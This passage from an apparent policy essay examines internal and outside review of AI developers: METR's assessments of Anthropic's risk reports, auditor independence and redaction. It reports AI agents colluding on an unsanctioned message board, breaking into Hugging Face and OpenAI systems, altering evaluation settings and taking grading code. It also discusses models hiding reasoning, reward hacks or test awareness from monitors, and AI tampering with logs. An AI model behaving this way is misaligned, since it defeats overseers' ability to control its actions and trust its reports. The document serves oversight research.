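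Other large developers also have review bodies, with different links to the board. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of staff reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, such decisions go to internal councils on safety and responsibility. In both companies these bodies belong to the second line, because they advise on decisions or take part in them. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, also from February 2025, is closer to Schuett's proposal because it is subject to the company's existing internal audit and board oversight. This does not establish that Microsoft's auditors have examined a release decision or have the expertise to do so.

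### Channels for raising concerns

A review team learns only some of what other employees know, so companies also need a way for those employees to report problems. Anthropic lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff can choose who receives a report of a breach, and the options must include an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, a board member must be among the recipients. The board also receives a quarterly update on all such reports, including those the company could not substantiate, which makes it harder for executives to hide a report by declaring it unfounded.

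AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, points out that this policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. A danger that the Responsible Scaling Policy leaves out may therefore fall outside the reporting channel too. Anthropic said that other policies, which it had not published, dealt with other misconduct. In February 2026 it added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. None of these promises protects an employee as firmly as a law would.

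### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation is a hard test of whether employees can check their employer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work, because it lacks the staff and expertise to do it all. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers at Boeing, who reported directly to the agency. Under a system Boeing adopted in 2009, the company selected and managed these engineers, known as authorised representatives. They were supposed to act for the FAA, but Boeing paid them and controlled their careers.

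Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. An investigation by the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives found in September 2020 that a pilot in a 2012 Boeing simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, and had judged the result catastrophic. Several authorised representatives later knew of the test result, but the committee found no evidence that they or anyone else at Boeing had told the FAA.

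The committee also obtained a Boeing survey from 2016, when the company was seeking certification for the MAX. Of the authorised representatives who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing was in a hurry because Airbus was already selling a more efficient competing aircraft. The survey does not prove that pressure kept any particular engineer silent, since an engineer may also have thought that the simulator result was unimportant or that someone else had passed it on.

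Other people at Boeing misled the FAA more directly. The company admitted in a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. The group did not learn that Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds, and airline pilots' manuals did not mention the software. A jury acquitted one of the two technical pilots of fraud in 2022.

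Gomez and colleagues mention the MAX as a case in which Boeing had documented procedures but did not follow them. That description fits what the FAA found in Boeing's production after a panel blew out of a 737-9 in January 2024 better than it fits the MAX's certification. The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the process did not make Boeing's representatives independent enough. An auditor who checked only whether everyone had followed the rules might therefore have found little wrong.

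Under a law Congress passed in December 2020, the FAA must approve each person a manufacturer selects for this work, those people may contact the FAA directly, and a manager who interferes with them can be fined. Boeing also reorganised the unit. In February 2024 an expert panel required by Congress found that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but that some remained, particularly in Boeing's decisions about pay and furloughs.

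The comparison with AI holds for employees' incentives. Boeing's representatives had access and expertise that outsiders lacked, and they worked to a deadline set by competition. The company had found the dangerous result, which was in scope, but nobody flagged it to the FAA. Reviewers at an AI company may also know about a worrying test result, and their careers may be controlled by the executives who want to release the model.

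In other respects AI reviewers are in a weaker position. The representatives acted for a regulator that could refuse to let the aircraft fly, whereas Anthropic's stress-testers and OpenAI's advisory group act only for their employers. Aviation also has detailed standards for how rare dangerous failures must be, so an engineer who objects can cite a number, while an AI reviewer often has to argue about whether a risk is "low" or "very low". Investigators reconstruct almost every airliner crash, so an engineer who stays silent can expect someone to ask why. Harm from an AI model may be hard to trace to a decision made months earlier.

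The AI case is better in one respect, because Anthropic published its internal reviewers' criticisms along with the report they criticised, while the concerns of Boeing's representatives stayed inside the company until investigators obtained them. An AI developer could go further and copy Boeing's survey, asking its reviewers anonymously whether they feel pressure to approve. Boeing had its survey results about two years before the first crash, so collecting the answers would not be enough. They would have to go directly to the board.

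## Outside review of a developer's own assessment

An outside reviewer has less to lose than an employee by telling a developer that its safety argument is weak, but usually knows much less about the model than the people who wrote the argument. Since 2025, METR has tried to overcome this lack of knowledge by reviewing Anthropic's risk reports with access to nonpublic information.

An outside reviewer examines the developer's argument instead of testing the model. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can hide its intentions gives it tasks and watches what it does. A reviewer takes the developer's claim that the model cannot hide them and checks whether the developer's evidence supports it. She may find that a test was too easy to provide much evidence, or that the conclusion depends on an assumption nobody has checked. A review can address questions that are hard to settle by testing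 a finished model, such as what its developers rewarded during training. But the reviewer works mostly with evidence that the developer produced, so she may approve a well-argued report whose facts are wrong.

### METR's review of October 2025

In its pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic listed nine routes by which Claude Opus 4 might contribute to a later catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models. It also made three general claims as evidence against all nine: the model was unreliable at highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed consistent across interactions.

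The review began on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic gave a small group at METR the unredacted draft. METR soon received a draft of the internal reviewers' critique as well. Anthropic also shared the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below its threshold for dangerous autonomy, and allowed METR to ask Apollo Research, another organisation that tests models, what it had seen in an early version.

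METR then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions on which METR expected its conclusions to depend. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain its answer. METR had introduced the checklist that summer when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made it more confident that its test results were not misleading. The version for Anthropic included these assumptions:

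- Nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce an ability relevant to Anthropic's thresholds for autonomy or AI research.
- Training had not directly penalised the model for writing about scheming, deception, reward hacking or other misaligned behaviour in its chain of thought.
- Nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform at any point in training, and Anthropic had been running monitoring that should have detected this.
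- Anthropic had shared everything it knew that researchers would consider essential for estimating the upper limit of the model's dangerous autonomous abilities.

The last item is the most useful against selective disclosure. A company that leaves an awkward fact out of a report can later say the fact seemed unimportant, but that excuse is much weaker if it has confirmed in writing that it held back nothing essential. But METR could not publish Anthropic's answers, or even which assumptions the company had confirmed, so readers cannot hold Anthropic to them.

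Because Anthropic's written answers could be wrong, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them, to check whether they believed the same things. Anthropic asked for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and METR could approach other employees privately. By the time METR finished its review, it had interviewed only one person, whose beliefs did not differ substantially from the company's answers.

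One interview is a weak check. Suppose that a share *q* of the relevant staff know that an answer is false and would tell an interviewer. If METR interviews *n* people chosen at random from a large staff, its chance of learning about the false answer is:

P(METR learns of it) = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If a fifth of the staff know, one interview has a 20% chance of exposing the false answer and ten interviews have an 89% chance. Staff who volunteer when their employer asks may not be typical, so the real chances could be lower.

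METR also asked Anthropic to let employees read the completed checklist, so that anyone who noticed an error could object. This interferes with the interviews, because employees who have read the company's answers can no longer answer independently.

After reading the answers, METR asked for more detail on the accuracy of Anthropic's monitors, the "deceptive AI persona" in early versions of the model, the growth in computing power between models, the pressure that training had put on the model's reasoning, and any whistleblowing about the report. Anthropic responded on all five subjects, but METR could not directly verify the estimates of computing power. On whistleblowing, Anthropic said it had received no reports of breaches of its policy related to sabotage.

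Both documents changed as METR and Anthropic exchanged drafts. METR raised six significant issues and 17 minor ones in an earlier version of its review, and three significant and nine minor ones in the published version. METR called an issue significant if it created real uncertainty about a claim without affecting the report's main conclusion. Subtracting one count from the other doesn't give the number of problems Anthropic fixed, because some of the final issues were new and Anthropic had also dealt with points that METR raised in conversation.

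The drop suggests that Anthropic took the criticism seriously, but it reflects an improvement in the report, not in the model. A company can remove an objection by adding evidence or by deleting a weak sentence. Readers who see only the final versions can't tell how good Anthropic's argument was before METR helped improve it. For its first two reviews of 2026, METR dealt with this by reviewing the original and revised reports separately and recommending that readers use the review of the original.

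In the 2025 review, METR graded 16 of Anthropic's claims and agreed or mostly agreed with all of them, but three significant issues remained. One was that Anthropic had rated how complex each kind of sabotage would be without explaining how it had worked this out. METR thought existing models might be able to sabotage safety research or poison training data at a company that took no precautions. The other two issues concerned what a model might do without writing it down. METR's questions also revealed an error on that subject.

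### Training pressure on the model's reasoning

Much of Anthropic's case depended on the claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. If a model has to plan a harmful act in writing, staff who read its reasoning and find no such plan have good evidence that it isn't planning one. The evidence is weaker if the developer has penalised the model during training for what it writes in its reasoning, as Google accidentally did in 2026, because the model may have learned to leave incriminating thoughts out.

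Anthropic first answered on the checklist that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. It later described publicly, in the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, how it had addressed such pressure in Opus 4 and two later models.

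A question from METR led Anthropic's staff to inspect the training process and discover the error, which Anthropic's internal reviewers had missed. One possible reason is that insiders assume a colleague has already checked something, while an outsider deciding whether to rely on the word "negligible" will want to know the actual amount.

The first answer was probably an honest mistake, since a company that wanted to conceal the pressure is unlikely to have investigated it on request and corrected its own report. But if Anthropic had stood by its answer, METR would probably not have found the error. Interviews expose a false answer only when some employees know it is false. Here the staff had misunderstood what happened in training, so the share *q* may have been close to zero, and even in ten interviews, every employee might have sincerely agreed with the company.

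METR thought the pressure made two of its objections more serious. The first was to Anthropic's argument that a model would need to write out any effective strategy for hiding its motives. METR replied that a model might avoid writing about a misaligned goal by intuition or because training had taught it to, much as a person can avoid an awkward subject without deciding to. The second was that the model might have learned to recognise tests without mentioning them in its reasoning, in which case Anthropic's alignment tests would show how it behaves when it knows it is being watched. METR thought Anthropic had overstated how firmly it could rule this out.

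Anthropic and METR also had a minor dispute about how to tell whether a model has learned to hide reward hacking. During training, the hacks Anthropic caught in Opus 4's code fell at the same rate as the mentions of hacking in its reasoning. Anthropic argued that the mentions would have fallen faster if the model had been learning to conceal its hacks. METR did not think this was clear. Google's experiment a year later gives Anthropic's argument some support, because mentions of hacking fell while signs of actual hacking rose. But Anthropic could count only the hacks it caught, so a model that got better at hiding hacks in both its code and its reasoning could have produced the same figures.

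METR still thought it unlikely that Opus 4 was concealing serious misalignment, citing its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

METR originally recommended that Anthropic avoid putting unnecessary pressure on its models' reasoning, and Anthropic suggested steps in that direction for future models. The problem came up again in the August 2026 risk report, and Mowshowitz titled one section of his commentary on it "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot". Anthropic disclosed the problem in its own report this time, which is an improvement, but a reviewer's recommendation does not oblige a developer to change how it trains its models.

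### Four reviews in 2026

METR has reviewed four more of Anthropic's risk assessments since the pilot.

| Review | Subject | Main material | METR's view of the risk | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal critique, checklist, answers from staff | Very low | The model might hide misaligned goals without planning to in writing |
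| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, other internal material, METR's own tests | Very low but not negligible | The model might have recognised alignment tests |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Report, other internal material, METR's own tests | Very low | Anthropic's evidence did not establish this |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment | Anthropic's internal report only | Low, as a best guess | Anthropic's methods might not detect a higher risk |
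| 5 November 2026 | Automated research | Internal report, extensive company data, staff interviews | Low | The models might have crossed a warning threshold |

METR agreed with Anthropic's rating every time. METR's reasons are more informative than its verdicts, which don't show on their own whether the ratings were right or METR is reluctant to reject one.

In March, METR worried mainly that Opus 4.6 might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests and behaved better in them than elsewhere, a problem known as evaluation awareness. METR also thought several of Anthropic's supporting claims were weak without further analysis and experiments. Besides Anthropic's evidence, METR had its own measurement of how long a software task the model could handle and preliminary results from several unreleased tests (METR, 2026).

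METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have this evidence when it decided to release the model. A reviewer will not have it either when a company asks whether a new model is safe to use internally, so reviews before deployment have to rely more on the developer's own tests.

In May METR accepted Anthropic's rating for automated research but not the staff survey behind it. It criticised the survey's small sample, a miscounted answer, the framing of the questions and the coarse response options. METR's earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. METR recommended that Anthropic improve the survey and report evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

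METR also found a gap in the overall argument. Anthropic had concentrated on whether a model could fully automate research, but a model might greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it, and this could also contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR covered them in a second review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, but still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

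The review of 20 October covered the misalignment section of the August report. Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight", since they had only Anthropic's internal version of the report and had begun before the company announced fuller access for outside evaluators. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July 2026, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

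The reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, and these led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have been too optimistic, and the review corrects this. But readers cannot see the examples, so they have to trust the reviewers' judgement instead of Anthropic's.

The reason behind the October rating matters because a company can reuse a good safeguard or training method on its next model, but an argument that the present model is too weak to do serious harm no longer applies to a stronger one. METR had also relied on limited capability in 2025, when it decided that its doubts about Opus 4's reasoning did not change the overall verdict.

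By November METR had much better information about how quickly capabilities were growing, because Anthropic had provided data for METR's study of AI's contribution to research at the company. The data covered several stages of training, and Anthropic also supplied test scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the main finding, which was that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR had pointed out in May that Anthropic's argument overlooked this kind of partial automation.

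METR used the same access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models covered as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. That would mean the report was too slow to warn of future danger, even if it was right about the present risk.

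Access to private data seems to have mattered here. Mowshowitz notes that the results from unreleased models make it hard to maintain that progress had continued at its old pace apart from a single jump, though someone who looked only at released models could argue this. He also writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so if he is right, what the reviewers saw inside the company made them more worried.

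Even this much access left room for disagreement. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' study alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Her comment, which Mowshowitz quotes, is firmer than METR's review. Timing may explain part of the difference, because the review concerned the models of mid-July and Cotra wrote in November.

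### The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

METR used a different method after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. There was no long safety argument to review, so the outsiders examined the incident itself. METR published an outline a week after the disclosure, according to its *Updates*, listing the questions that outsiders should try to answer after such an incident and the access they might need. Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk then investigated. Two came from METR and one was a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

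METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which lasted several days. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) emphasises that coordination let the agents pursue goals that none could have achieved alone. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the evaluation, rather than stealing the answers.

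In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), OpenAI gives its own account of some of the agents' actions that month. The company says that on 19 July, five agents built on the work of others to run commands on its research computers, and that they changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. The account covers which systems the agents reached and what they did there, while METR's investigation was mainly about how the agents cooperated and what they were trying to achieve.

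Outside review is especially valuable on the question of motive, because the evidence is open to interpretation and the company has an interest in the answer. Anthropic had such an interest when it first interpreted its own cybersecurity incidents. In the Hugging Face case, people outside OpenAI made the interpretation and published evidence for it.

The outside reviewers' finding about motive is tentative. They had six days and could not query the main model involved, so they could not rerun it with altered evidence, as Anthropic had done with its own models. They had to infer its motives from what the agents had already written and done.

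Cotra (2026) thinks outsiders should do more investigations of this kind. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She therefore considers checking these claims less urgent than producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Other developers could then copy methods that work, and scientists who gain less from rapid progress could join the debate over safety standards.

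The objection applies to some of the claims METR reviewed. In 2025 METR complained that Anthropic had not said how complex a task had to be before Opus 4 would be unable to hide its reasoning. Without that threshold, almost any result could be made to fit the claim. But reviewing an argument can produce evidence. METR's question about training pressure led Anthropic to replace a vague reassurance with the results of a search, and Anthropic then had to change its report.

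The Hugging Face report partly meets Cotra's own standard. It has an appendix on methods but does not include the investigators' prompts or code, so another team could not repeat their analysis exactly. Cotra believes a careful reader can still interpret the findings about as well as she can.

### What a reviewer has to take on trust

A reviewer can find gaps in the argument she is shown, but she is much less likely to find a fact that the developer has left out, particularly if nothing in the argument hints at it. When METR asked about training pressure in 2025, it already knew that such pressure could undermine Anthropic's case. It could not have asked about a problem that neither it nor Anthropic had imagined.

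A developer can also leave something out while sincerely believing that it has shared everything. Anthropic's first search for cybersecurity incidents missed one of the four. If the company had given METR only those results, it would have honestly assured METR that there were just three incidents. Anthropic also reports that the same outside partner built all four tests in which the incidents occurred. A reviewer who knew that one partner had built the first three might have asked to see all of that partner's tests, but she would have needed Anthropic to tell her who had built them.

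Outside reviews, like internal audits, are limited by which subjects they cover. METR's published list includes reviews of the misalignment and automated research sections of Anthropic's 2026 reports, but no reviews of the sections on biological and chemical weapons. Even a thorough review of the February report's automated research section would not have exposed the lapse in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters.

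Reviewers depend less on the developer's good faith when they have their own evidence, such as METR's tests of Opus 4.6. METR staff have also spent three weeks at a time attacking internal monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI, and they found new vulnerabilities at both companies. A colleague from Redwood Research joined them the second time. The developer usually still has to provide the system or the records.

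Those records may become less reliable. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could start to hide evidence of their misbehaviour, and urged companies to protect the tools that record what their agents do as carefully as other critical security systems. Otherwise, even an honest developer could give a reviewer logs that its own model had altered.

Tests run by outsiders can reveal things that the developer did not select. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during its tests of Claude Mythos 5. The institute had the evidence first, so the public did not have to wait for Anthropic to find it. Anthropic's assessment of its four incidents did not cover this one, but the company said it planned to examine those transcripts as well.

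## Independence of outside auditors: selection, pay and the right to publish

Company insiders usually see more than outsiders but publish less. Letting an outsider work inside the company and read what employees read may not remove this tradeoff, even if someone else employs her. The developer has to agree to let her in, and its conditions can give it some of the influence over her that it has over its own staff.

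### Four powers a developer may keep

A developer may choose the auditor, pay her, end her access, and veto or redact her report. Each of these powers can bias what the public learns, even if everyone is honest.

Competent auditors may judge the same evidence with different severity, and a company can often tell from their earlier reports which one is the most lenient. If it hires that one, the report will be more favourable than the average auditor's would have been. Payment by the company gives the auditor a reason to stay lenient, because she may want next year's contract.

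A company's power to end access matters most to auditors who take no money. An organisation that exists to study the most advanced models needs companies to keep giving it access, and METR acknowledges that its work relies on strong relationships with those companies.

A company with a veto can stop a report from being published. A right to redact only lets it remove passages, but this can leave readers unable to see the evidence for a published conclusion.

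A simple inequality describes the temptation to write a lenient report. Let *V* be the value to the auditor of future work with the company, in fees or in access. Let *a* be the chance that she loses this work after a critical report, and *b* the chance that she loses it after a lenient one. Let *q* be the chance that someone exposes a misleading report, and *L* what she would then lose. Her self-interest favours honesty when:

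(*a* − *b*) × *V* < *q* × *L*

Suppose future work is worth 100 to an auditor, and criticizing the company raises her chance of losing it from 10% to 50%. Leniency is then worth 40 to her. If exposure would cost her 200 but is only 5% likely, the expected penalty is 10, so the arrangement relies heavily on her conscience. Reducing the company's control over her future work or checking her reports more often could improve it.

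### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The strongest causal evidence on these powers comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state requires many polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report them to the regulator, and each plant normally chooses and pays its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement for 233 randomly selected plants out of 473.

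At these plants, the experimenters assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. The fee was high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. Technicians then remeasured the same pollutants at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the technicians'. The other 240 plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

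Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report an excessive reading as compliant. The plants they audited also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, and most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters.

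Because plants were chosen at random for the new system, Duflo and colleagues could attribute the difference to the reform. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the reform didn't work simply by replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Under random assignment, a plant could no longer punish an auditor by hiring someone else, and the repeat measurements made false readings more likely to be caught. The reform made these changes together, so the experiment does not establish how much each contributed. Random assignment might achieve little without repeat measurements, because an auditor could still save effort by inventing the readings.

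### What carries over to AI

The basic lesson also applies to AI audits. Auditors who depend on their clients may file false reports even about something as measurable as soot, and changing who appoints and pays them can greatly reduce this. A public body could keep a list of qualified AI auditors, assign them to developers at random and pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to. A second team could repeat a sample of the auditors' tests.

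Repeating tests would work best for results such as a model's score on a hacking exercise. It would work less well for a risk rating, because two honest auditors can disagree about whether the evidence supports "low" or "very low". Gujarat's regulator had a numerical limit for each pollutant, and the technicians could tell whether an auditor's figure was roughly right.

The small number of AI auditors is another difficulty. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and enough auditors to make random assignment meaningful, but few organisations can assess the most advanced AI models. If only three or four can do the work, a developer may find any of them acceptable, and each needs to stay on good terms with every developer.

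An AI auditor also depends on the developer for much of the evidence. A pollution auditor can measure emissions at the chimney, but an auditor investigating how a model was trained needs the developer's records. Even a randomly assigned auditor with a fixed fee could report honestly on a misleading selection of those records.

The fall in pollution in Gujarat may be the result least likely to carry over to AI audits. Gujarat's regulator could penalise a plant or even close it, so managers had reason to cut pollution when auditors reported it more truthfully. A critical report from a voluntary AI evaluation may embarrass a developer without forcing it to change anything.

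There is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators falsify results as Gujarat's auditors did. The Gujarat experiment is most relevant to how auditors are selected and paid, while the main disputes about AI evaluators are now over access and publication, partly because the best-known evaluator takes no fee.

### METR's terms in 2026

In 2026, METR worked with AI developers under several sets of terms, three of which show how the balance between access and publication has changed.

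| | Four-company pilot, February to March | Embedded staff at Anthropic, announced in October | Study of research acceleration at Anthropic, published 5 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The most capable internal models, their raw chains of thought, and non-public information | Workspace, company equipment and internal tools for six people | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews |
| Veto | No company approval of the public report | No veto over METR's conclusions | METR controlled its conclusions |
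| Redaction | Any non-public information about the company | Certain sensitive findings | Any non-public information |

In the pilot, METR wrote a private report for each of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote a public report covering all four. The companies received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response. METR considers this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit some reports for approval. It also designed the exercise to review whole companies periodically rather than particular models, which gives a developer less chance to time a review around a favourable release.

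Any company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the final report includes every company that started. A developer that disliked its private report could leave, and the remaining companies might look typical even though they were only the ones willing to stay. If METR had been free to announce withdrawals, a company would have faced some consequence for leaving, though fewer might then have joined.

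METR also used its discretion in ways that favoured the companies. It mentioned redactions only when it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions, so it did not disclose the removal of some interesting supporting details. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

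Leaving out a weak claim is normally good practice, but METR's explanation refers to working relationships, which gives some reason to doubt that it would have dropped an equally weak claim that flattered a company. Avoiding comparisons between companies is a more serious compromise, because a customer or legislator may particularly want to know which company monitors its agents worst. METR disclosed these compromises itself and stands by its conclusions.

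The embedded arrangement began with a promise by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started receiving access close to an employee's. Anthropic argues that some safety information would help malicious actors or competitors, so evaluators should study it privately and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It also holds that evaluators should own no equity in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally.

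Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the six evaluators could publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Giving up the veto is a real concession, although Anthropic still chose the evaluator. Anthropic had held a veto, which it did not use, over the misalignment review that METR published five days after the announcement.

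On 9 November, METR (2026) published its summary of a pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, still under the old terms. Anthropic could edit the summary, as with Mythos 5.1. METR had ordinary programming access to the model and some information from Anthropic, and it wrote down its observations on 23 September, before the new terms. Readers therefore have to check the terms of each METR report separately, even when two appear in the same week.

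### More access and more redaction

METR had unusually deep access for the November study of research acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study for eleven weeks. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received permission to test the unreleased models itself.

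Partway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. This shows that a developer can narrow the scope of an outside study after it has begun. The withdrawal is not evidence that the result would have been bad, because METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the question. METR could at least tell readers about the withdrawal, which the pilot's option of a silent exit would have prevented.

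METR's access let it see a difference between Anthropic's internal and public reporting that a reader of public documents could not have noticed. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the internal version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true overall figure could plausibly be higher, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the internal figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

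The public wording was true, since 1.97 is less than two, but its readers would probably have imagined a slower pace than people who saw the number. An outsider with inside access can correct this kind of selective emphasis.

The same study also shows how the tradeoff can return at publication. METR saw much more of one company, Anthropic, than it had in the pilot, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Deeper access shows an evaluator more information that a competitor would value, which gives the developer more reason to censor her. Inside access therefore shifts much of the restriction from what she can learn to what she can publish. The public still gains when she can state a conclusion that the company would not have published.

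OpenAI's newer agreements, signed on 16 November with four assessors including METR and Apollo Research, have a different restriction. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

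Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a monitor was off for a month. Apollo can report this if the logs confirm it. If there are no logs, OpenAI can decline to attest, and Apollo can then disclose only that OpenAI declined and how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but employees may be the only source for something that nobody wrote down.

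Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but argues that OpenAI has not provided the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. He also thinks that the work of Goodfire, an interpretability company and one of the four assessors, looks like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal is a good sign, but an assessor that a developer might buy has an unusually strong reason to please it.

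### What readers gain from knowing about a redaction

Without a notice that a company has removed evidence, readers may assume that they are seeing all of it. For the November study, METR also published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers can see which parts of the argument they have to take on trust. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement that does not come from more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

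A notice also gives people something specific to ask about. On 27 November a committee of the British House of Commons wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. A week later, White (2026) replied for Anthropic in a letter, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report. White repeated Anthropic's commercial reason for the redactions, conceded that they make METR's work hard for others to verify, and said the company continues to assess this tradeoff.

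Anthropic gave the committee a reason for the redaction but no evidence. The reason is plausible, because a rival could use an estimate of how much a new training method helps. But the public could use the same estimate to judge how soon a dangerous model may arrive. An estimate can be both commercially sensitive and an unwelcome safety finding, so a reader cannot tell from the reason alone whether the company would have redacted a more reassuring figure.

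Readers also can't tell from a notice which conclusion the missing evidence supports. They have only METR's interpretation, and Brinsa reports that not all the evaluators agreed with the estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed. The published benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable assumptions produced figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers who doubt the central estimate cannot check how much the redacted evidence narrows this range.

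Another reason to publish evidence, according to Cotra, is that it lets outsiders judge the evaluators. Scientists would still have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but they could check its reasoning, and a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. This check is weakest when a company redacts the most important evidence, so readers of the November study have to rely unusually heavily on METR's competence and independence.

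### The dispute over METR's independence

When Amodei promised embedded evaluators, he compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that it is not, and called the comparison a malicious lie. The essay appeared on 16 September, a month before Anthropic announced the detailed arrangement.

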